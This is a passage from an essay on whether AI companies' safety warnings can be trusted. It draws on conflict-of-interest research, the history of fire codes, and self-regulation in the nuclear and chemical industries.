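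Someone who thought that talk of extinction was a marketing stunt would be unlikely to give up that much to repeat it. Coxon also wrote that many AI executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose milder words in public, according to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. If so, their public warnings understate how worried they are. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, his reply was an admission against interest.

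A resignation shows that a person believes something, but the belief may be wrong. People who resign are also likely to be more worried than colleagues who stay, so their views are a poor guide to what the average employee thinks. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he was worried about what the race would lead it to do. He also still owns shares in OpenAI, so a determined cynic could claim he profits from making AI sound powerful.

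The companies themselves have sacrificed much less. TechRadar reported in September that no company backing Amodei's plan had named a model it would delay. Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and briefly stopped its internal cybersecurity tests. El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA* reports that two days after supporting the call for a slowdown, Elon Musk announced plans for four new versions of his company's model, Grok, and that Altman announced a large launch that week and six more to follow.

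El Espectador does not conclude that the companies were lying. Each company may want a slower race and still expect to lose ground if it slows down alone. A hypocrite and a sincere executive would both keep building in that position, so the companies' decision to continue is weak evidence either way. A long delay to a finished model would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, because a company that did not believe its own warnings would have little reason to accept the loss.

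That assumes a slowdown would be expensive. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* (2026), Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, argues that it would suit the big developers because most of their business customers don't use the newest models. The developers could save billions of dollars on training and keep selling the models they have. She also expects a slowdown to lead to rules against their cheaper competitors, including Chinese models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But if slowing down were profitable for each company on its own, one of them would presumably have done it already. More plausibly, a slowdown pays only if every company joins in, which is true of both a good safety agreement and a cartel.

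### Why sincerity does not remove the conflict

Even sincere executives may favour their own interests without noticing. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and use it to explain why American accountants approved false company accounts around 2000. They argue that deliberate corruption is probably the exception. Most professionals do not notice how pressure to please a client builds up, and they look harder for flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence.

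Moore and colleagues hypothesize that in cases like Enron, an auditor may come to help hide a client's violations gradually. In the first year, the auditor allows an accounting practice at the edge of the rules. In the second, the client goes just past the edge, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it. By the fourth, they are hiding it together. Moore and colleagues do not document this sequence for any particular audit.

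If people can be biased without knowing it, a sincere denial of bias is very weak evidence of impartiality. In 2000 a representative of the accountants told regulators, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." He may well have believed it. The regulators were looking for a memo that would prove corrupt intent, but people who are unaware of their bias have no reason to write one. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk.

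Similarly, Coxon told Mills that at the AI companies there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. Anyone who wants to keep building has a reason to believe that a rival is close behind and less careful. That belief may also be true, which makes the bias hard for the people who have it to notice.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea on 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each auditor read five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. No money was at stake, and the consent form had mentioned "Auditor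 independence and bias", so the auditors had reason to be careful. The effect is modest, and the values the auditors put on the disputed items showed no statistically significant difference between the groups.

In two further experiments, volunteers had to argue for one side in the sale of a company and then value the company privately, with a bonus for matching impartial experts. Their private valuations favoured the side they had represented, which suggests that they believed what they had argued.

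*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that having advisers declare their interests, an obvious remedy, can make matters worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the full details. The researchers asked 147 students to estimate or give advice on the value of six jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more the closer they came to the true value. "Advisers" could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

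In one group, the advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the estimators guessed too high. One of those two groups of estimators read a note in large, bold type that disclosed this, and the other did not. All the advisers also wrote down their own private estimates, with a bonus for accuracy. The averages were:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
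|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4. The estimators discounted the advice more, but by less than $2.50, and that increase was not statistically significant. Their average guess happened to match the true average almost exactly, because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice raised their guesses. But individual guesses were so scattered that the typical error grew by about 30%.

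Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, and that others may have felt a warning made exaggeration fair. A second experiment, with 261 people and the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, produced the same pattern among advisers. Those with an incentive to push the price up suggested $236,137 on average when nobody disclosed the incentive, and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting.

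In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener learns less from a biased expert because only vague messages can be believed. But the listener is not fooled, because he knows about the bias and allows for it. The estimators in the coin experiment also knew about the bias, but they corrected for it too little. Everyone in the debate about AI knows that the companies have a commercial interest, but they too may be correcting for it too little.

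Students judging jars of coins are in a very different position from legislators considering a draft bill, and later evidence is mixed. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also find that disclosure can backfire, but suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that disclosure helped in some experiments. They argue that it works best when the experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, and less well when advisers don't notice their own bias.

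In *Biased Advice*, Robertson (2010) repeated the estimators' half of the coin experiment online, with advice based on the original averages. People whose adviser had a disclosed conflict missed an unbiased expert's valuation by $6.49 on average, compared with $4.85 when the conflict was not disclosed. People with no adviser missed the true value by $11.65. These errors are measured against different benchmarks, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that biased advice was much better than none.

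Robertson also found that disclosure helped when people could also consult an unbiased adviser, and that having such an adviser mattered more than anything else he tested. However, people were poor judges of when they needed one, so he doubts they would reliably seek one out.

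## Who wrote the real fire codes?

Many fire codes in the United States came from insurance companies with a great deal of money at stake, not from disinterested people, as the comparison with an arsonist implies. Companies whose products start fires or help them spread have also tried to shape fire-safety rules, with much worse results.

### The insurers' building code

In the nineteenth century, one large fire could ruin the companies that insured a city. An 1835 fire in New York bankrupted 23 of the 26 local fire insurers, according to the historian Dalit Baranoff. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted 68 of the roughly 200 insurers doing business there, and policyholders recovered only about 40% of what all the insurers owed them.

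Fire insurers had much to lose from fires, but for a long time they mostly wanted higher prices rather than safer buildings. In 1866, 75 insurers formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters to set uniform rates. That attempt failed because of competition and the next because of a recession, and in 1877 the Board left prices to local agents and turned to fire prevention and statistics. Even then, many insurers did not much care how often buildings burned. *Conflagration in Baltimore* (Rhodes, 2015) quotes the sociologist Marc Schneiberg as saying that executives could tolerate high losses because "they would just raise rates". Insurers also did not usually charge less for fire-resistant buildings, so owners had little to gain from building them.

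Early in the twentieth century, insurers found it harder to pass their losses on. By 1906, 19 states had passed laws against price-fixing by insurers, and groups of large industrial firms were insuring one another instead. The Baltimore fire of 1904 destroyed more than 1,500 buildings. Firefighters who came from Washington to help found that their hoses did not fit Baltimore's hydrants. Two years later, the San Francisco earthquake and fires wiped out all the underwriting profit that American insurers had made since 1860, according to *Insurance for Physical Climate Risk Management* (Crawford and Goh, 2025).

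The Board published a model building code in 1905. It had no power to impose the code, but many city governments chose to adopt it, in whole or with changes. The Board also spent $183,635 inspecting 55 large cities and told each one what to fix. Within eighteen months of the first report, 43 of those cities had spent a total of $5 million on their fire defences. Rhodes notes that they did this partly to lower their insurance rates. Insurers could therefore reward cities for complying, even though they had no legal power to punish a city that ignored them.

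Insurers also paid to have new products tested. Electric wiring worried them, and in 1893 they hired a young engineer, William Henry Merrill, to inspect it at the Chicago World's Fair. The following year, insurers' associations gave him the money to start a laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In 1895 Merrill's team of three ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. UL later charged manufacturers for inspecting and certifying their products. A tester that depends on such fees has a reason to please manufacturers, but UL's main backers were insurers, who would have to pay if a product UL had approved burned down a house.

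The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) began in 1896 as an effort to standardize sprinkler installation. According to the NFPA, installers within a hundred miles of Boston were using nine different standards, and insurance executives wanted one. Sprinkler makers also stood to gain, since building for one standard is cheaper than building for nine, and a code that requires sprinklers increases sales. In 1911 the NFPA took over the National Electrical Code, which all 50 states now use.

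Insurers shared the public's interest in preventing fires, but not in keeping prices low. A committee of the New York legislature investigated the industry in 1910, hoping to find profiteering. Baranoff reports that the committee found mostly modest profits and recommended that insurers keep setting rates together, under state review. By the early 1920s, nearly thirty states regulated rates in some way. Governments thus let insurers draft safety rules but supervised them more closely on prices, where they had a reason to cheat their customers.

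A historian whom Rhodes quotes says that no American city has since lost its entire centre to a fire that began from a single spark. Better firefighting and the spread of electricity also helped, so it is hard to say how much the code contributed.

### When the voters sell pipes

The NFPA's rules worked less well when some of the people voting on them wanted to keep a competitor out. By 1980 nearly all electrical conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building, was steel. Indian Head, a company that had begun to sell plastic conduit, asked the NFPA to approve it in the electrical code. An expert panel agreed, and the proposal then needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting.

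The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes what followed. Steel companies and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The steel group paid more than $100,000 for memberships and expenses. Its leaders told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. None of the recruits spoke about the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. On appeal, the association's board found that the steel group had circumvented the rules but had not broken them.

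Indian Head sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million for lost profits, which the law then tripled. Allied Tube argued that its conduct was no worse than lobbying a legislature, which American antitrust law allows. The Supreme Court disagreed, because no government had given the NFPA any authority and some of its members had an economic interest in restricting competition. The court still thought private safety standards could be valuable if they rested on objective expert judgement and if the procedure kept interested members from biasing the result.

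The jury also found that the steel companies had acted partly because they genuinely believed plastic conduit was unsafe. This belief had some scientific basis, since the plastic might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. But the steel companies would have gained from the ban whether or not the danger was real, and builders would have paid for it. The NFPA approved plastic conduit for buildings of one or two storeys in its 1984 code, and for all buildings in 1987.

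### Tobacco companies and the burning sofa

Cigarettes were long the leading cause of fatal fires in the United States and played a part in one in four fire deaths, according to *From strange bedfellows to natural allies* (Barbeau, Kelder and colleagues, 2005). Typically, a smoker drops a cigarette on a sofa or bed, where it smoulders until the furniture catches fire. A cigarette that goes out when nobody is puffing on it is less likely to start a fire.

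Unlike the insurers, tobacco companies did not bear the losses from the fires, which fell on smokers, their families and their neighbours. But a company that changed its cigarettes risked losing customers who disliked the new ones. The industry said publicly that a fire-safe cigarette was not technically feasible and that smokers would not accept it. Its internal documents, which became public after a legal settlement in 1998, show that it had produced one years earlier and never put it on the market.

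Congress asked for studies instead of setting a standard. A 1984 law created a group to find out whether cigarettes could be made less likely to start fires. Four of its fifteen members came from the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, but the group still concluded in 1987 that such cigarettes were technically feasible and might be economically feasible. A second law, in 1990, told a government laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to develop a test for fire risk. As the Harvard School of Public Health and American Legacy Foundation's *"Fire Safer" Cigarettes* (2005) points out, neither law gave any agency the power to regulate cigarettes as a fire hazard. The companies therefore continued to decide for themselves whether to make safer cigarettes.

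Meanwhile, the industry blamed the furniture and argued that sofas and chairs should contain flame retardants. But its executives knew that the public would sooner believe firefighters and burn victims, many of whom wanted the cigarettes changed. The companies spent millions of dollars on grants to fire-service organisations and on consultants to win those organisations over. The Chicago Tribune's 2012 investigation, *Chemical companies, Big Tobacco and the toxic products in your home*, describes how they invested in a national group of fire officials who would spread the message about furniture. Flame-retardant makers, who stood to sell more chemicals, went further and created a fake consumer watchdog. The newspaper also reported tests that cast doubt on whether the retardants worked.

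In Yandle's story of the bootleggers and the Baptists, the two groups need never meet. Here the companies that stood to profit paid the advocates for safety, and invented advocates when they could not find suitable ones. A legislator who heard a fire official call for safer furniture had no easy way to know that a cigarette company had helped to fund the official's organisation.

The states eventually set the standards that Congress had not. New York's took effect in 2004 and used a test that NIST had developed. A technician lights a cigarette, lays it on layers of filter paper and watches whether it burns all the way down. The technician does this 40 times, and that type of cigarette passes if no more than a quarter burn to the end (Yau and Marshall, 2014). The test requires no help from the manufacturer, because anyone can buy the cigarettes and the filter paper.

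Tobacco companies objected that they could not comply with a patchwork of state laws, but the laws were similar enough for them to sell the same cigarette everywhere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fire-Safe’ Tobacco Mandates Multiply*. By then, the fire service had largely changed sides. The NFPA founded a coalition for fire-safe cigarettes in 2006, and all 50 states now have such laws.

The laws seem to have saved lives, although it is hard to say how many. The US Fire Administration, a federal agency, relayed an estimate from New York that deaths in fires started by smoking materials had fallen by 33%, but thought it too early to see a trend across the states (USFA 2009). A later comparison of states, *The impact of state fire safe cigarette policies on fire fatalities*, adjusted for demographic, economic and housing differences and found significant reductions in both smoking-related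 fire deaths and fires started by tobacco products. Markowitz (2010) points out in *Where There's Smoking, There's Fire* that a decline in smoking would also reduce fires, so a before-and-after comparison like New York's probably gives the cigarettes too much credit.

### California's electricity companies

Unlike the tobacco companies, which had little reason to prevent fires because others paid for them, California's electricity companies ought to have been very careful. Since a court decision in 1999, they have had to compensate people whose property burns in a fire started by their equipment, even if the company was not at fault.

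The largest of them, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), was not careful enough. In 2017 its equipment started 17 of the 21 major fires in northern California, including fires that killed 44 people. In 2018 one of its old and badly inspected power lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. It filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing up to $30 billion in fire claims.

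The way California sets electricity prices helps explain this. A utility earns a fixed profit on its investment in equipment, but none on operating expenses such as maintenance and tree trimming. If it spends less on operations than the regulator allowed for, it keeps the difference. Managers who skimped on maintenance could therefore report higher earnings at once, whereas a fire might come years later or not at all. And as with Shavell's nuclear utility, the worst fires could cost more than the company could pay.

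The state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, employed no specialists in wildfire prevention between 2008 and 2018. In 2012 it told the state's other two large utilities to write fire-prevention plans, but let PG&E make a "good faith" effort to determine whether it needed one. PG&E decided it did not, and sent in a six-page summary of its precautions. In 2008, campaigners had proposed that utilities report every fire their equipment started, not just those larger than 100 acres. PG&E and another utility objected, and the commission did not require this until 2014.

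After the fires of 2017, the state legislature made every utility write a wildfire mitigation plan. The first plans were due in 2019. The procedure, as it stood in 2023, divides the work as follows:

1. The utility drafts a plan covering three years and updates it annually. The plan has to explain how the company will inspect its lines, clear vegetation and decide when to shut off the power in dangerous weather.
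2. A state body, the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, approves the plan or sends it back for changes. It compares each utility's practices with those of the others and asks a company that does less to explain why.
3. The Office inspects equipment in the field and audits the clearing of vegetation. The utility reports on its own compliance, and hires an independent evaluator from a list approved by the Office.
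4. If the utility has not followed its plan, the Office can recommend a penalty, but only the commission can impose one.

A utility with an approved plan can also apply for a safety certificate, which requires it to tie executive pay to safety and have its safety culture assessed. The certificate is valuable because California has a fund that helps utilities pay fire claims above $1 billion, and a utility with a certificate can more easily draw on the fund without having to repay it. Investors would probably sell their shares in a utility that lost its certificate. But the certificate also reduces how much a utility can lose in a fire, and that potential loss was its main reason to be careful.

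The early results were mixed. In 2020 the Office issued certificates even though it had found "serious deficiencies" in every utility's plan. It argued that it would otherwise have had to reject plans for years, and that it could not hold a company to a plan it had not approved. It did not finish reviewing PG&E's compliance with the 2020 plan until February 2023, when it concluded that the company had not substantially complied. By then PG&E was working on later plans. The state auditor noted in 2022 that a company's failure to carry out earlier plans did not affect whether it got its next certificate. As of 2023, the Office had never refused a certificate, and a refusal might raise electricity prices for the public.

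People who work with the system nevertheless said in 2023 that the risk of fires from power lines had fallen significantly and that the Office had quickly become competent. They may be biased in its favour, and a few wet years can make any fire policy look effective, but the system is still a large improvement on a six-page summary.

PG&E's plans also show how a company can favour its own interests while proposing more safety. The company wanted to bury many of its power lines, which nearly eliminates the risk of fire from them but is extremely expensive. Burying lines counts as investment, so PG&E would earn a profit on it. Replacing bare wires with insulated ones removes somewhat less risk at a much lower cost. Another utility, Southern California Edison, calculated that a dollar spent on insulated wires reduced the risk four times as much as a dollar spent on burying lines.

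The same liability rule had a better effect on San Diego Gas & Electric. After its equipment started a fire in 2007 that killed two people and destroyed more than 1,500 homes, the company took many precautions that nobody had required. In 2008 it asked permission to shut off power in dangerous weather, and the commission refused. Such shutoffs later became standard practice. The difference between the two companies suggests that having to pay for fires makes a company more likely to prevent them, but that some managers do not take the threat seriously until their company has caused a disaster.

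### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through combustible cladding and insulation added during a refurbishment. The British government, not the industry, wrote the building regulations. But the regulations relied on fire tests, and manufacturers chose what to send to the laboratories and what to tell customers about the results.

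The public inquiry into the fire published its final report in September 2024. It found that the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation had been systematically dishonest. Arconic, which made the cladding panels, knew from its own tests that they burned far more dangerously when folded into the shape used at Grenfell than when riveted flat, and it kept this from the market. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, passed a large-scale test in 2014 with the help of fire-resistant boards, then left the boards out of its description of the tested wall.

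The inquiry also blamed the organisations that were supposed to catch such tricks. It found that the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, which ran the Celotex test, was complicit in misleading the market. The British Board of Agrément, which issued certificates for building products, had been too anxious to keep the manufacturers as customers. The government was also at fault, because it had known for years about the danger of combustible cladding and had not acted.

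The manufacturers were not going to live in the buildings, and the residents could not check the products themselves. A sceptic can test a cigarette with some filter paper, but to repeat a test on a cladding system he would have to build a wall several storeys high and set fire to it. He would also have to know exactly what was in the original wall, which Celotex had concealed.

### Private and public authors

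The public rule failed at Grenfell, while the insurers' private code of 1905 worked fairly well. A broader comparison also suggests that private authorship is not the main problem. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990) compares private and government standards for four hazards. The government standards were more often the stricter ones, sometimes excessively so. But the private bodies were not always lenient, partly because some of their members pressed for safety and partly because they worried about lawsuits. They also tended to act earlier and to keep revising their standards, whereas agencies were likely to wait for a disaster, write one standard and leave it alone. California's regulators did wait for a disaster, but four pairs of cases are too few to establish a general rule.

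In these histories it mattered more whether the people writing the rules would pay for a fire and whether someone else could check their claims. Neither condition was enough on its own. Insurers paid for fires for decades before they did much about them, because they could pass the cost on to their customers. PG&E was liable for its fires, but for years nobody with the necessary expertise examined its precautions. It was known how cigarettes started fires, but cigarette companies could ignore NIST's test until a state was willing to make it law.

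## Why did self-regulation do better in nuclear power than in the chemical industry?

American nuclear utilities and chemical companies both began to regulate themselves after disasters turned the public against them. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979. The chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Companies wrote the standards in both programmes, but chemical companies also judged their own compliance, and their trade association never expelled a member for failing to comply. INPO, by contrast, sent inspectors to every nuclear plant, and a utility that ignored them risked trouble with its insurer and with a federal agency that could shut down its reactors.

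### Chemical companies promise to improve

Union Carbide ran the Bhopal plant, but the whole chemical industry lost the public's trust. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. A company with a good record therefore suffered for its competitors' bad records, which gave it a reason to want them to improve.

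The Canadian chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1985, and the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified its own version in October 1989. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

The American association required all of its roughly 180 members to take part. Six codes listed more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, accidents, workers' health, transport, customers and neighbours. The codes set out what companies had to organise but let each company choose its own goals. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not specify how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

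Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to verify it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law also limits how far rival companies may punish one another.

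Scholars disagreed about whether this could work. Some expected dirty companies to join for the reputation and then change very little, since outsiders could not tell them from other members. Others thought the association's many meetings would replace formal penalties, because leading companies could embarrass or teach the laggards at the meetings.

### Did members clean up faster?

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database where factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and these members owned roughly a third of the plants.

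A pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They based the weights on the legal thresholds for reporting a spill, which are one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for the mildest. A pound of the most toxic chemicals therefore counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the mildest. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and compared each plant's actual emissions with that estimate.

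Companies that joined the programme tended to be larger, better known and dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they reduced their emissions, measured against those of similar plants, more slowly than non-members did. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period and improved faster after 1990 than before, but members improved no faster than they had before the programme began.

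This comparison has a selection problem, because the companies that joined may have differed from the rest in ways the data don't show. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, for instance, or already made the easy improvements. King and Lenox therefore also compared each company with itself over time, and the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. The safest reading is that the study found no sign of a benefit and some weak signs of harm.

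Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tackled the selection problem more directly, with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if politicians in New Jersey press a company to clean up its plant there, joining Responsible Care costs the company less because it has to do some of the work anyway. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, even though nobody has put new pressure on that plant. A change in the Louisiana plant's emissions is then more likely to be an effect of membership.

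Membership in the chemical industry's programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of reductions. Membership might have this effect if it reassured regulators and campaigners, who then put less pressure on the company.

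The exact figure is uncertain because the method assumes that events in New Jersey affect Louisiana only through membership. A company might instead fund the clean-up in one state by neglecting its plant in the other, which would make the programme look worse than it was. An earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and measured pollution per employee. It found no reduction on average, and an increase of 7–9% in toxicity-weighted air pollution under some assumptions. In none of these results did the programme make members cleaner, but they differ on how much dirtier it made them, if at all.

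The programme seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Estimates for the same years range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the method. Explosions are much more likely to make the news than routine chemical releases, so companies may have been more afraid of disgracing the industry through an accident.

### Outside auditors arrive

In 2002 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. The system started in 2005, and all members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

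Two studies of the new system found no clear effect, though neither rules out a small benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

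The way the audits worked may explain the result. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study, auditors visited headquarters and plants to confirm that the company had a system for setting and tracking environmental goals. They did not hold it to any particular level of emissions, so a company could pass the audit and pollute as much as before. Over time, the codes also had less to add to government rules, which covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. As of 2013, the association had never expelled a member for breaking the codes.

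### How INPO works

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", alongside stricter government rules. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the national commission's report on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how INPO operated around 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites.

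INPO inspected every site every two years. Each team had about 20 people, of whom a third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two writing and reviewing their report. They watched how operators performed in a simulator and examined areas such as training, maintenance and whether staff learned from mistakes. INPO avoided checklists because they encourage people to tick boxes. It paid salaries comparable to the industry's so that it could employ inspectors who knew as much as the people they inspected.

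INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5. About 40% got a 1, a slightly larger share got a 2, and 10–15% got a 3 or 4. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

Once a year, INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others, who might offer to lend him people to fix the problem. At dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the plants with a 1 in front of everyone. A former utility executive compared the recognition to winning an Academy Award.

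The executives could be frank with each other because their discussions were private. INPO gave a plant's results only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers, and removed the plant's name before sharing lessons with the rest of the industry. Its members also try to keep its documents out of lawsuits, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). People who live near a plant therefore cannot find out how INPO has graded it.

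The utilities own a mutual insurance company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to the plants themselves. NEIL reads the grades at INPO's office and charges well-rated plants less. If its losses are large, it can also demand ten times the annual premium from every member, according to Captive International (2019), although it had never done so. One utility's carelessness could therefore cost all the others money. No utility had tried to leave INPO. One that did would have to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss cancelling its cover.

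The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order plants to close and inspects them separately from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's self-regulatory body. The NRC met INPO four times a year to discuss general trends, and INPO notified it of serious problems at particular plants. INPO's procedure for an unresponsive member starts with a conversation between chief executives, moves to the utility's board if necessary, and ends with suspension, which would make it harder for the utility to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

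The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote the first in-depth study of this system, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another, since another serious accident anywhere could have ruined them all. Industry officials told him that before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". Rees judged INPO highly successful. King and Lenox, drawing on his work, list several advantages INPO had over Responsible Care. It had far fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility could help a weaker one without losing customers. The NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could also punish utilities that did not do their part.

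### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

The case that made INPO's reputation began in December 1984, when its inspectors reported serious safety problems at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO was dissatisfied with how the owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded, and followed up with more inspections, meetings and letters. On 31 March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down. Operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games and fighting with rubber bands and paper balls, according to a timeline by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

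Philadelphia Electric then sent the NRC a plan for restarting the plant. A panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the plan as seriously flawed, and INPO criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* quotes INPO's president, Zack Pate, calling Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

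Trade associations very rarely help remove the leaders of a member company, as INPO did. But INPO had complained privately for more than two years before the shutdown, and the company had not fixed the plant. The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the NRC's order. Even so, INPO prevailed only when the plant was closed and Philadelphia Electric needed the government's permission to reopen it.

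Neither INPO nor the NRC acted in time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, maintenance workers found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel, according to the NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. Cooling water had leaked through cracks and left behind boric acid, which had eaten away the steel over several years. Nobody was hurt, but the lid is one of three barriers that keep radioactive material in. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the incident the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

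The NRC had allowed the plant to postpone a shutdown for crack inspections. According to Lochbaum (2016), in *Rapid Regulator Response*, the agency announced in April 2002 that Davis-Besse was one of the country's top-performing plants, on the same day that it reported how badly the corrosion had reduced safety. An NRC task force concluded that the damage was preventable and that the owner, the industry and the NRC had failed to follow up relevant experience from other reactors, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

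Passing on such experience is one of INPO's main jobs. If it was already inspecting each plant every two years, its teams must also have visited while the steel was corroding. Because its grades are secret, the public could not see whether it had rated the plant as highly as the NRC had. INPO later called the incident a "defining moment", sent recommendations to every American plant and checked how each had responded. Still, having two sets of inspectors is useful only if one can catch what the other misses, and at Davis-Besse the owner's maintenance workers found the hole, not either set of inspectors.

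### How much of the improvement did INPO cause?

American nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. According to INPO's 2007 report, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier levels.

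INPO attributes this to the industry's efforts and its own support, but other causes were at work over the same years. The NRC regulated and inspected the plants throughout, and the industry standardised designs and operations. Reactors also earn more when they run without interruption, so utilities would have wanted fewer shutdowns even without INPO.

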